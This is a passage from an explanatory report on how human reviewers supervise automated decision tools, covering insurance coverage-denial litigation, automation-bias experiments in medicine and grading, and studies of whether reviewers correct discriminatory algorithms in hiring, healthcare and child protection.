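The company must also identify the staff involved in refusals for a sample of 300 patients, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Elkins did not require it to disclose the tool's source code or the medical guidelines behind it. This may be a small loss for judging the quality of supervision, because the evaluation records, unlike the code, could show whether managers penalised disagreement. She expressly deferred the question of whether UnitedHealth uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions.

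The patients argue that they overpaid for their insurance, because their premiums were meant to buy a review by clinicians that they didn't get. UnitedHealth has since added a defence against this claim, the "filed-rate" doctrine, which generally prevents people from using a lawsuit to challenge a price that a company has filed with a regulator. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) explains the overpayment theory and objects that the company raised this defence too late. If the doctrine applied, the overpayment claim could fail without anyone examining how the medical directors worked, although the patients also seek compensation on other grounds.

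On 1 September 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed the new defence and gave the patients until 14 October to disclose their experts. Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gives them until 31 December to ask to represent everyone affected, and the case should be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may move because Elkins asked both sides in September to propose changes to the timetable.

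### Cigna's PxDx and refusals in batches

ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), by Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong, describes the insurer's PxDx system. The software compares the code for a test or procedure with the code for the patient's diagnosis. If the pair is not on Cigna's list of acceptable combinations, the claim goes to a company doctor, who can sign refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. ProPublica reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

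At that pace, 300,000 refusals take about 100 hours of doctors' time, and one person could clear the invented plan's 3,000 monthly files in an hour. Nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so if the figure is right, the doctors' expertise and formal authority made no difference to these claims.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It says that PxDx is a simple sorting tool that involves no AI and speeds up payment for common, relatively cheap tests and procedures, and that nobody is denied care because the review happens after treatment. That is an important difference from nH Predict, which concerns patients who are still in a nursing home, but a patient whose insurer won't pay may still owe the bill. Cigna's description also leaves the doctor's role unclear. Her signature adds nothing if mismatched codes are enough to justify a refusal, but she has to look at the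 patient's records if the refusal needs a medical judgment.

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*), and a federal judge allowed part of the case to proceed in March 2025. As in the UnitedHealth case, the judge ruled on whether the allegations could support a claim, not on whether they were true.

### Recognising nominal review from outside

Regulators, journalists and patients' lawyers rarely see a reviewer at work, but they may be able to obtain her decision times. The useful figure is how long she had the file open, not how long the patient waited. An average can also mislead, because a reviewer in the invented plan who spent 40 seconds on half her files and about 18.5 minutes on the rest would still average 9.6 minutes. Dozens of refusals with the same time stamp are harder to explain, unless the policy plainly excludes the treatments.

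A high rate of agreement with the software proves little by itself, but comparing reviewers helps. Suppose the invented plan randomly divides its 3,000 files among four reviewers, so that each gets 750 files containing about 150 errors. If one reviewer overrides 130 recommendations and the others override about eight each, the difference must come from the reviewers, since their files are alike. Someone can then reread a sample to see who was right. If all four override eight, it could mean that none of them is reading the files, even though the plan may present it as consistency.

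With a tool like nH Predict, an outsider would need the predicted discharge date to compare it with the date coverage ended. Christine Huberty, a Wisconsin lawyer who represents Medicare patients for free, told STAT that she often found the algorithm's report only after filing a legal complaint. NaviHealth said that it routinely shared the findings, if not the report itself, with doctors and patients.

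Performance targets are the most direct sign of whether reviewers are free to disagree, because they show what the organisation wanted from them. They may appear in evaluation forms, bonus schemes or warnings to staff. A written policy of independent judgment is weak evidence on its own, since an insurer can have one and still pay reviewers according to how closely they follow the software. Outsiders usually learn about targets from employees or through a court order like the one against UnitedHealth.

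Patients can more easily notice when reasons are missing or interchangeable. Amanda Ford, who arranges rehabilitation for patients leaving a Massachusetts hospital, told STAT that insurers always gave the same "canned response", that the patient could manage with a lower level of care. If a reviewer had properly considered the case, the reason would mention facts about the patient and explain why the treating doctor's argument was not enough. Even a detailed letter from the insurer is weak evidence of such a review, because software can now write one. The treating doctor can learn more by phoning the reviewer, as California's law allows, and asking about a particular letter in the file.

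## Choosing what the reviewer sees and when

Even a reviewer with enough time and authority works from a screen that other people designed. In the invented health plan, the file of the woman with arthritis could open with the words "recommend refusal" or with her doctor's letter. Researchers have tested several such design choices on doctors, teachers and members of the public, but rarely on people who review requests for care. An insurer can use their results as a guide to what might work, but would still have to test it in its own office.

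### Before or after the recommendation

A recommendation can change where people look. In the mammography experiment on errors of omission, eye tracking showed that readers looked less often and more briefly when the software had missed the cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They had searched less, rather than weighing the evidence and rejecting it.

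A wrong suggestion can also pull a judgment towards it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave radiologists software that suggested a rating on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. Experience offered more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers saw brain scans on which software had marked aneurysms that weren't there. Inexperienced readers called 63% of these scans unremarkable without the software but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both with and without it. An insurer may therefore get some protection from hiring senior reviewers, but can't count on it.

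The obvious remedy is to have the reviewer record her own decision before seeing the software's. Sánchez proposes this for clinicians, but as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* gives some idea of what might happen. Radiology residents rated mammograms, then saw the software's output and could revise their answers. Some changed a rating because the software had pointed to something they had overlooked. About as many did so because they trusted the software more than themselves, even though they had judged the images first. When only their confidence changed, trust in the software was the main reason.

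This order also makes good advice less useful. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on diagnostic software, which found that suggestions help most before a doctor has formed a hypothesis and very little afterwards. This is a serious drawback in diagnosis, but it matters less in prior authorization, where the reviewer's job is to correct the software.

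The larger drawback is the extra time. If reviewers in the invented plan must read each file before seeing the recommendation, the software can't shorten their reading, and they also need time to compare their answer with the software's. At two extra minutes a file, 3,000 files would add 100 hours a month, most of another reviewer's working time.

The plan could instead hide the recommendation at first in a random tenth of the files, which would add only ten hours. It would then have a record of its reviewers' decisions before and after they saw the software's advice. Suppose they approved 60 of the 300 requests at first but only 30 after seeing the advice. Someone would have to reread the other 30 to find out which decision was right, but the plan would know how much the software had influenced its reviewers. Laux and Ruschemeier thought this comparison would be too expensive to produce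 for a lawsuit. Recording a first judgment might also make reviewers more careful. Dratsch told RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, that people who feel accountable for their own decisions may be less prone to automation bias.

### An instruction or a finding

Software can present the same output as an instruction or only as a report of what it found. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested this difference on 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each participant read summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis line about men in a mental health emergency, and for each one chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as Black or white and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

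Participants who worked without AI treated these groups alike. Others received advice from a language model. The researchers had deliberately biased it, using only 2,000 short example sentences, to suggest the police more often for Black and Muslim men. Some of the participants who received advice saw an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help"), while others saw only that the model had flagged the call for risk of violence.

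Clinicians who saw instructions took on the model's bias. Their odds of calling the police became about 1.5 times as high for Black men as for white men, and were similarly raised for Muslim men. Among those who saw flags, Adam and colleagues found no significant difference by race or religion. That result is inconclusive on its own, because the estimate for Black men was too imprecise to rule out the same 1.5 ratio. The better evidence is that an instruction from the biased model to call the police almost tripled clinicians' odds of doing so, whereas a flag from it had no detectable effect.

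Flags also influenced clinicians less than instructions did when the model was unbiased. Clinicians' odds of calling the police rose 2.7-fold after an instruction from the unbiased model but only 1.6-fold after a flag. Switching from instructions to flags therefore reduces the harm from bad advice but also loses some of the benefit of good advice. Where the software is very accurate and the reviewer isn't, the lost benefit could outweigh the harm avoided.

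For the woman with arthritis, the instruction would be "refuse" and the finding would be "no record of the cheaper drug". Unlike the instruction, the finding names a fact that the reviewer can look up, an advantage that Adam and colleagues didn't test. If the reviewer searches the file for the drug's name, she will find the letter on page 12.

The severity of a recommendation also seems to matter. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), teachers were asked to grade a piece of student work that already carried a wrong score, attributed either to an AI system or to a human. More than 1,300 teachers in Greece saw a score of five out of ten for work that deserved either an eight or a two, according to *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026). A checklist showed them which parts of the answer were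 correct, so they had the evidence to fix the score.

When the score was too harsh, the teachers' final grades were 22% further from the correct grade if they believed AI had produced the score. The label made no significant difference when the score was too generous. The teachers seem to have taken strictness as a sign of competence, since their ratings of the grader's ability and responsibility explained more than half of the effect. Most of them said they didn't want to use AI for grading. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* adds that younger, more highly qualified and more technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade.

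A recommendation to refuse care is harsh, so if reviewers react as these teachers did, they will be least critical of the software when a mistake would harm the patient most. But the teachers each graded only one piece of work, and they had no employer who gained from low marks, so the effect could be weaker or stronger in an insurer's office. Hiding the software's role would be a bad solution. Reviewers would soon guess it, and they can't stay alert to automation bias, as they are meant to under the EU's AI Act, if they don't know they are dealing with a machine. If the software instead gives a neutral finding, such as "earlier drug not confirmed", reviewers still know the source but don't see a harsh verdict that might look rigorous.

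### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to let the reviewer check the software's reasoning, but it can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. Spitzer and colleagues tested both possibilities with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or more scans. Some worked alone. The rest received advice from GPT-4, an older language model, in one of three forms: an answer with no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation.

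| Advice from GPT-4 | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | How often they accepted a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bare answer | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step explanation | +12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. It did so compared with the list, but it didn't make radiologists any better at rejecting wrong diagnoses than the bare answer did. Their gain over the bare answer came mainly from accepting more of the correct diagnoses, and from GPT-4 being right slightly more often when it had to reason step by step (80% of cases, against 75%). The last column matters more than the average for a reviewer whose job is to catch mistakes.

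The list did worst, possibly because five named diagnoses look complete and discourage people from thinking of a sixth. A benefits agency could create the same problem with a screen that lists five grounds for refusal. An official might pick the most plausible one without considering whether to refuse at all.

Studies of other kinds of explanation are no more encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI prediction. When the software also highlighted the parts of the image that had influenced it, accuracy rose only to 88.5%, an insignificant gain. In a 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues in the medical journal JAMA, clinicians diagnosed hospital patients less accurately after seeing predictions from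 systematically biased models, and image-based explanations did not significantly reduce the harm.

The arthritis case suggests why explanations help less than expected. The software could explain that the policy requires patients to try a cheaper drug first, that the record doesn't show that this patient did, and that the request therefore fails. The reasoning is valid, but one of the facts is wrong, and a reviewer can discover the error only by checking the record. Language models' explanations also don't always reflect how the model reached its answer, as Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge.

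Explanations add little reading time. GPT-4's step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words, and its bare answers averaged 63. At 240 words a minute, the difference would add about 26 hours a month across the invented plan's 3,000 files. The greater danger is that a reviewer under pressure reads the explanation instead of the record. Linking each claim to the page that supports it might reduce this danger. But a claim that something is missing has no page to link to, so the software would have to show which documents it had searched.

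### Confidence signals

Reviewers could use their time better if they knew which recommendations were doubtful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) in Lahore tested one way of telling them. They gave 72 physicians six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. In three of the cases, they had planted a serious error in the advice. All the physicians had training in using AI, which had not been enough to protect participants in an earlier trial from flawed advice, as NEJM Clinician reports.

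Half of the design was a general reminder of fallibility. Physicians in the treatment group saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests. They also saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average confidence of three language models from different companies. ClinicalTrials.Veeva, which reproduces the trial's registry entry, gives the planned rules:

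- Red meant that the average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- Orange meant that it was above that level but below 100%.
- Green required 100% confidence, and even then the screen kept a standard safety warning.

Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician belonged to scored the quality of the diagnostic reasoning. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This result is encouraging because the trial was randomised and used real errors, but the interval is consistent with anything from a barely noticeable gain to a large one. The score also combines several elements, including the alternatives physicians considered and the next steps they proposed, so it doesn't directly measure how often they caught errors. Because the treatment group saw both the reminder and the traffic light, their effects can't be separated.

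An overall accuracy figure helps people judge how suspicious to be of an AI, but not which errors to look for. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops in which people with expertise in psychology or computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers. Many tried to check every answer, which left about 15 seconds for each, and found this frustrating and ineffective. They wanted to know the AI's particular strengths and weaknesses. For a reviewer at the invented plan, "often misses treatment under a previous insurer" would probably be more useful than "80% accurate".

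### When the rating models share the error

A traffic-light rating helps only if the models that produce it detect the mistake in the advice. According to the registry entry, the planned raters in Lahore were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.1 had also supplied the advice. Averaging the three models' ratings reduces the influence of one that is badly calibrated, but it can't remove an error that all three make.

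The trial was easier than everyday use in one respect. The researchers had inserted the errors, whereas in everyday use GPT-5.1 would have to recognise its own. Models from different companies may also make the same mistake if they work from the same incomplete information. If all three read a summary that leaves out the letter on page 12, all three will confidently support the refusal.

A false green light could then be worse than no light, because it tells the reviewer to relax. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. (They also found that people generally gave the AI's predictions too little weight, so reviewers won't necessarily follow every green light.)

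In the invented health plan, this could lead reviewers to catch a smaller share of the errors affecting group B than of those affecting group A. Suppose they catch half of all wrong recommendations without a signal, but with one they catch 70% of the errors marked red and only 20% of the others. The rating models recognise most of the errors affecting group A but make many of the group B errors themselves, so a larger share of group B's errors goes unmarked.

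| Invented health plan, one month | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong recommendations to refuse | 330 | 270 | 600 |
| Of these, marked red | 270 | 150 | 420 |
| Corrected without a signal | 165 | 135 | 300 |
| Corrected with the signal | 201 | 129 | 330 |
| Wrongful-refusal rate without a signal | 2.6% | 9.9% | 3.9% |
| Wrongful-refusal rate with the signal | 2.1% | 10.3% | 3.6% |

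The signal raises the overall catch rate from 50% to 55% but leaves group B slightly worse off than before. Group B's qualifying members are now five times as likely as those in group A to go without care, up from 3.7 times. A manager who looked only at the overall rate would call the signal a success.

Before introducing such a signal, a plan could test it on old files with known answers and count how many wrong recommendations get a green light in each group. It could also use a check that is likely to fail in different ways from the main software. For example, searching the whole record for the name of the cheaper drug is much simpler than using three language models, but it would find the letter.

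### A warning about bias at the moment of decision

If an organisation knows that its software treats one group worse, it could tell the reviewer so on the screen. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea at Swansea University with 48 members of the American public, half Black and half white. The participants decided whether to grant parole to people whose profiles were adapted from real criminal records. The researchers had altered the profiles so that Black and white candidates, and men and women, had the same criminal histories and reoffended equally often.

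Each participant made decisions without AI help, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The chart showed the size and direction of the bias and which facts about the candidate contributed to it.

| | Alone | With AI | With AI and bias chart |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
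| Average gap in accuracy between Black and white candidates | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 58.9% | 56.6% |
| Usability score out of 100 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the chart made decisions fairer, and on most of their measures the gaps shrank significantly compared with people deciding alone. However, the number of decisions per participant rose along with fairness. With only four Black and four white candidates, a person can easily get three right in one group and two in the other by luck, which counts as a gap of 25 points. Someone with no prejudice who judged 60% of candidates correctly would show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. These figures are close to the reported ones. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and found that the differing numbers of decisions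 had no significant effect, but this calculation suggests that chance could explain much of the improvement.

The chart also concerned only ethnic bias, yet the gap between men and women shrank almost as much. A warning about one kind of bias may make people fairer in general, but both gaps could also have shrunk because of the larger number of decisions.

Whatever the explanation, the study doesn't show people correcting a biased system. The AI's recommendations were balanced across race and sex, and right only half the time. A random number generator produced the bias readings, so participants had no real bias to correct and could gain nothing by following the chart. A European Commission experiment with professionals comes closer to testing whether people correct bias. Participants also found the screen harder to use with the chart, and they correctly identified the direction of the supposed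 bias only about 60% of the time.

The invented plan could truthfully warn its reviewer that 30% of the software's recommendations to refuse are wrong for group B, and 16% for group A. She would then have good reason to read group B's files more closely, but the warning wouldn't show her which refusals to overturn. If she approved all 900 group B requests that the software recommended refusing, she would correct 270 errors but also approve 630 requests that don't meet the criteria.

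To act on the warning, she would also have to know which group each patient belongs to. Medical files often don't make this obvious, and displaying it could trigger her own prejudices. The plan could avoid this by having its monitor send more of group B's recommended refusals for a second reading, without telling the second reviewer why.

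## Whether reviewers notice and correct discrimination

The invented health plan could send group B's files for a second reading because it already knew that its software treated group B worse. Many organisations don't know whether their software does this and may rely on their reviewers to find out. The evidence on whether reviewers can do this is mixed. Professionals in a European experiment and an American hospital system did little to correct biased advice, while child protection workers in Pennsylvania corrected a good deal of the bias, apparently without intending to.

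### Why a reviewer can't see the pattern

A reviewer can usually find evidence of a plain error in the file. The software found no record that the woman with arthritis had tried the cheaper drug, but the letter on page 12 shows that she had. Discrimination is visible only when someone compares many files. Suppose the woman belongs to group B, and the software misses such letters more often for group B because more of its members attend clinics that send scanned paper. A reviewer who finds her letter corrects one mistake but doesn't learn that the software makes it more often for group B. If the reviewer overlooks the letter, the refusal seems reasonable, because the policy requires patients to have tried the cheaper drug and the summary doesn't mention that she did.

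A reviewer's experience may even mislead her. If the invented plan divides its files evenly among four reviewers, each receives about 525 files a month from group A, with 83 errors, and 225 from group B, with 67 errors. A reviewer who catches 40% of the errors in each group makes about 33 corrections for group A and 27 for group B. Going by memory, she would think the software treated group A slightly worse. To see that group B fares worse, she would have to know every patient's group, count her corrections for each group and divide by the number of files she received from it, which gives 6% for group A and 12% for group B.

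Even a reviewer who caught every error would underestimate the disparity between the groups. She would find that 16% of the recommended refusals in group A and 30% of those in group B were wrong, a ratio of about two. But among people who qualify, the software wrongly recommends refusal 3.7 times as often in group B as in group A. The reviewer can't detect this because she never sees the automatic approvals, which go disproportionately to group A.

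Software designed to predict the wrong thing can disadvantage a group even if its predictions are accurate for every patient. A reviewer who checks those predictions for errors will find none, and only a statistical audit will reveal the harm.

### What equal catch rates do to unequal errors

If reviewers catch the same share of errors in both groups, the ratio between the groups' wrongful-refusal rates stays at 3.7, as in the earlier example with a catch rate of 50%. The table compares a catch rate of 40% in both groups with the catch rates that would make the wrongful-refusal rates equal.

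| Invented health plan | Group A | Group B | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reviewers catch nothing | 5.3% | 19.7% | 14.4 points | 3.7 |
| They catch 40% in both groups | 3.2% | 11.8% | 8.6 points | 3.7 |
| They catch 40% in group A and 84% in group B | 3.2% | 3.2% | 0 | 1.0 |

With equal catch rates, the plan could truthfully report that human review had cut the gap between the groups by 40%, even though a qualifying member of group B was still 3.7 times as likely as one of group A to go without care. The gap matters more for counting the people harmed, and 108 members of group B get treatment because of the review. But the ratio is a better guide to whether the reviewers have corrected the software's bias or only reduced its errors in general.

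To bring group B's rate down to 3.2%, the reviewers would need to catch 84% of its 270 errors, leaving about 44 uncorrected. If they caught none of the errors in group A, they would still need to catch 73% of those in group B to make the rates equal. If they caught 70% in group A, they would need to catch 92% in group B.

### The European Commission's experiment

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested whether professionals correct a discriminatory system. The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. To simulate a job, the applicants added up numbers for five minutes. To simulate a loan, they received money that they could keep or partly repay. The researchers then trained AI models on the results to predict who would do well.

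They then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries to choose between two applicants, 12 times each. The professionals earned a few euros, depending on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers assigned them to three conditions:

- 460 decided without AI.
- 474 received advice from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality.
- 477 received advice from a "generic" AI, which used both. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

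The discrimination was much easier to see than it would be in an insurer's office. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, so participants could see when an applicant lost marks for being a woman.

The AI still influenced participants' choices. Participants without AI favoured women, those with the fair AI showed no gender preference, and those with the generic AI favoured men. Participants without AI also favoured Germans, and the fair AI did not change that. Gaudeul and colleagues report that the generic AI made participants less likely to choose Italians.

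The Commission's own summary seems to contradict this. *Fair decision-making* (EU Policy Lab, March 2024) reported that participants "largely ignored AI advice". Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They followed the generic AI about as often as the fair one.

Both accounts can be true because a small push has a large cumulative effect if it always goes in the same direction. Imagine 1,000 choices between an equally qualified man and woman, in which people left alone would choose the woman 520 times. If an AI recommends the man every time and changes only 50 of those choices, the woman wins 470 times. People have ignored the AI in the great majority of cases, yet a slight advantage for women has become a slight disadvantage. (These numbers are invented, but the reversal is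 the one the experiment found.)

EU Policy Lab also wrote that participants ignored the advice in line with their own discriminatory preferences. Participants' stated preferences affected their choices about as much with either AI as without one, so there was no sign that having an AI increased the effect of their prejudices. Their own bias and the AI's seem to have affected their choices separately.

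Participants' reluctance to follow advice gave women some protection, since always following the generic AI would have harmed women far more. But participants were just as reluctant to follow the fair AI, so they were not detecting discrimination. Most would also have earned more money by following either AI. An insurer whose reviewers distrusted all software could get the same limited protection, but it would also lose the benefit of the software's good recommendations.

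Afterwards, the researchers interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment and ran workshops with them. The volunteers saw themselves as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. When their own view of fairness conflicted with the company's interests, they put the company first. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

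Thirteen volunteers can't show how common these attitudes are. But a health insurer saves money on every refusal, so a reviewer with the same attitudes might leave a biased pattern alone even after noticing it. In the experiment, the generic models predicted performance more accurately than the fair ones (about 91% against 85%), so participants paid by results also had a financial reason to prefer the discriminatory advice.

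### Doctors and the score that predicted spending

The care programme score described at the start was a commercial product already in wide use. Unlike the bias in some hiring experiments, its bias was not planted by researchers. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied the score at a large American academic hospital. Their data covered about 6,100 Black and 43,500 white patients, and included the decisions made after doctors had seen the scores.

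The score left out race and predicted spending about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, care for Black patients cost $5,147 the following year and care for white patients cost $4,995. A doctor who compared the scores with the bills would have found nothing wrong. The bias appeared only when Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. A doctor could not notice an average difference of one condition by looking at a single patient.

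The hospital system automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who saw information from their records and insurance claims and had to consider whether they would benefit. Doctors could therefore enrol patients whose needs the score had underestimated. To see how far they did so, Obermeyer and colleagues compared actual enrolment with several simulated ways of filling the same number of places.

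| How patients enter the programme | Share who are Black |
|---|---:|
| Actual enrolment, including doctors' decisions | 19.2% |
| Random choice among patients with similar scores | 18.3% |
| Sickest patients (by predicted chronic conditions) among those with similar scores | 26.9% |
| Sickest patients by the same measure, whatever their score | 29.2% |

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors redressed a small part of the bias. Compared with random choice, the doctors' discretion raised the share of enrolled patients who were Black by 0.9 percentage points. Choosing the sickest patients at each score would have raised it by 8.6 points, so the doctors closed about a tenth of the gap. Across roughly 1,300 enrolments, counted per patient and year, that is about 12 more enrolments of Black patients, out of a possible 112. Even this small effect may be overstated, because the difference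 from random choice was not statistically significant (P = 0.83).

Enrolment also depended on administrative matters, such as which practice a patient attended, so some doctors may have tried to do more than the figures show. The simulated choices also used a prediction of illness that the doctors didn't have.

Enrolled patients accounted for 3.3% of all the active chronic conditions in the sample. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have given 3.4%, and choosing by predicted illness 6.4%. By this measure, the doctors were no better than chance at selecting sicker patients. If they had selected sicker patients, more Black patients would have entered the programme without anyone considering race, because Black patients were sicker at any given score.

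Changing the score achieved far more. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained their own models, the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group was 14.1% if the model predicted total cost and 26.7% if it predicted chronic conditions. (The larger rise to 46.5% that Sánchez reports comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the automatic threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two were equally ill.)

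The developer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients, where Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the developer and the researchers tried predicting a combination of health and cost, this excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. That measure differs from the share of patients enrolled, so the 84% isn't directly comparable with the doctors' tenth. Still, asking doctors to try harder, even for years, would not have come close to the effect of changing what the algorithm predicted.

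### Child protection workers who corrected the score

The best evidence on the other side comes from child protection. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether the agency should investigate the family. The tool gives a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child will later enter foster care or be the subject of another report. It uses records of past welfare contacts, criminal justice and health, among other things. Above a certain level of risk, the screen marks an investigation as mandatory, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide against one.

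De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied whether workers noticed when a temporary technical fault made some scores wrong. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers chose to investigate almost 60% of the cases whose true score was higher than the one shown, and about 30% of the others. The results of the investigations suggest that the workers were right. The agency offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, and to 15% of the others in that range.

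Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases marked as mandatory, and 57% of those marked mandatory only because of the fault. This may be partly because a worker who wrongly dismisses a report may leave a child in danger.

Although reviewers corrected some of the tool's errors, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change in the racial disparity in investigation rates after the tool was introduced. The rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. The study measured errors against the score the tool should have displayed, which could itself be biased.

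A second study of the same county compared workers with what the tool would have done alone. Its authors published corrected figures after the county gave them better data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, report these investigation rates for cases in which workers had a choice:

| Share of reported children investigated | Black children | White children | Gap |
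|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

Workers reduced the gap by 10.8 points compared with the tool alone, partly because they investigated fewer families. But if they had cut both groups' rates by the same proportion, Black children would still have been 1.36 times as likely as white children to face an investigation. The actual ratio was 1.16, so workers departed from the tool more often in favour of Black families. The invented plan would need this kind of unequal correction.

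The disparity in workers' decisions was almost the same with the tool as without it (the first row of the table), so workers may have prevented the tool from adding to a disparity rather than reduced one that already existed. The simulation also assumes that the agency would investigate every child the tool rated high-risk, which nobody had proposed. A smaller gap doesn't prove that decisions were better, either. In the original analysis, the tool alone was more accurate than workers using it, but in the corrected one it was slightly less accurate (48.4% against 50.4%), and Stapleton and colleagues no longer conclude that either was more accurate.

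The workers apparently didn't have to think about race to reduce the disparity. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes one worker who checked a family's criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse. The worker thought a prison term from ten years earlier had no bearing on the family's present situation. If old convictions raise the scores of Black families more often, anyone who disregards them for any reason will narrow the gap.

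Rittenhouse and colleagues (2026) are more positive about the Allegheny tool. In a paper accepted in May 2026, they find that its introduction reduced the disparities between Black and white children in both investigations and removals from home. They compare workers with the tool to workers without it, so their results support having workers use the tool but don't show how much of the benefit came from workers overruling the score.

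### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) gives stronger evidence that such a tool can help. The experiment followed 4,681 children in a large Colorado county. From November 2020 to March 2022, teams of about five social workers decided which reported families to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the teams could choose to consult a risk score similar to Allegheny's, and did so in at least 73% of cases.

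Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. Teams without the score investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children with similar risk factors. Teams with the score investigated low-risk Black children less often, at about the same rate as other low-risk children. Grimon and Mills detected no offsetting increase in harm.

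The result for Black children needs caution because they made up only 3.6% of the sample, about 170 children. Differences in harm between racial, ethnic and income groups roughly halved, but these estimates were not statistically significant. The trial was also part of a research programme led by people who develop such tools, and the developer supplied the scores and the random assignments.

The trial has a more basic limitation as evidence about human supervision, because people made the decisions for every family and only the availability of the score varied. It therefore shows that software can improve people's decisions and perhaps restrain their bias, but not that people restrain the software's bias. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than the tool would have done alone, with less over-investigation of Hispanic and low-income children. They had to model this comparison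 because legal and practical obstacles ruled out a group without human decisions.

### What the child protection workers had

The clearest difference is in the information available. Allegheny's workers knew what the caller had said and could open the original records, which still contained the correct entries when the score was wrong. In Colorado, the tool didn't use the current allegation, so the teams always had important information that the score didn't reflect. Their notes suggest that the score led them to discuss this other information more, including recent changes in the family.

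By contrast, Gaudeul and colleagues designed the Commission's experiment so that participants saw the same six facts about each applicant that the generic AI had used. Participants could object to the AI's use of gender, but they had no further evidence about who would do the job well.

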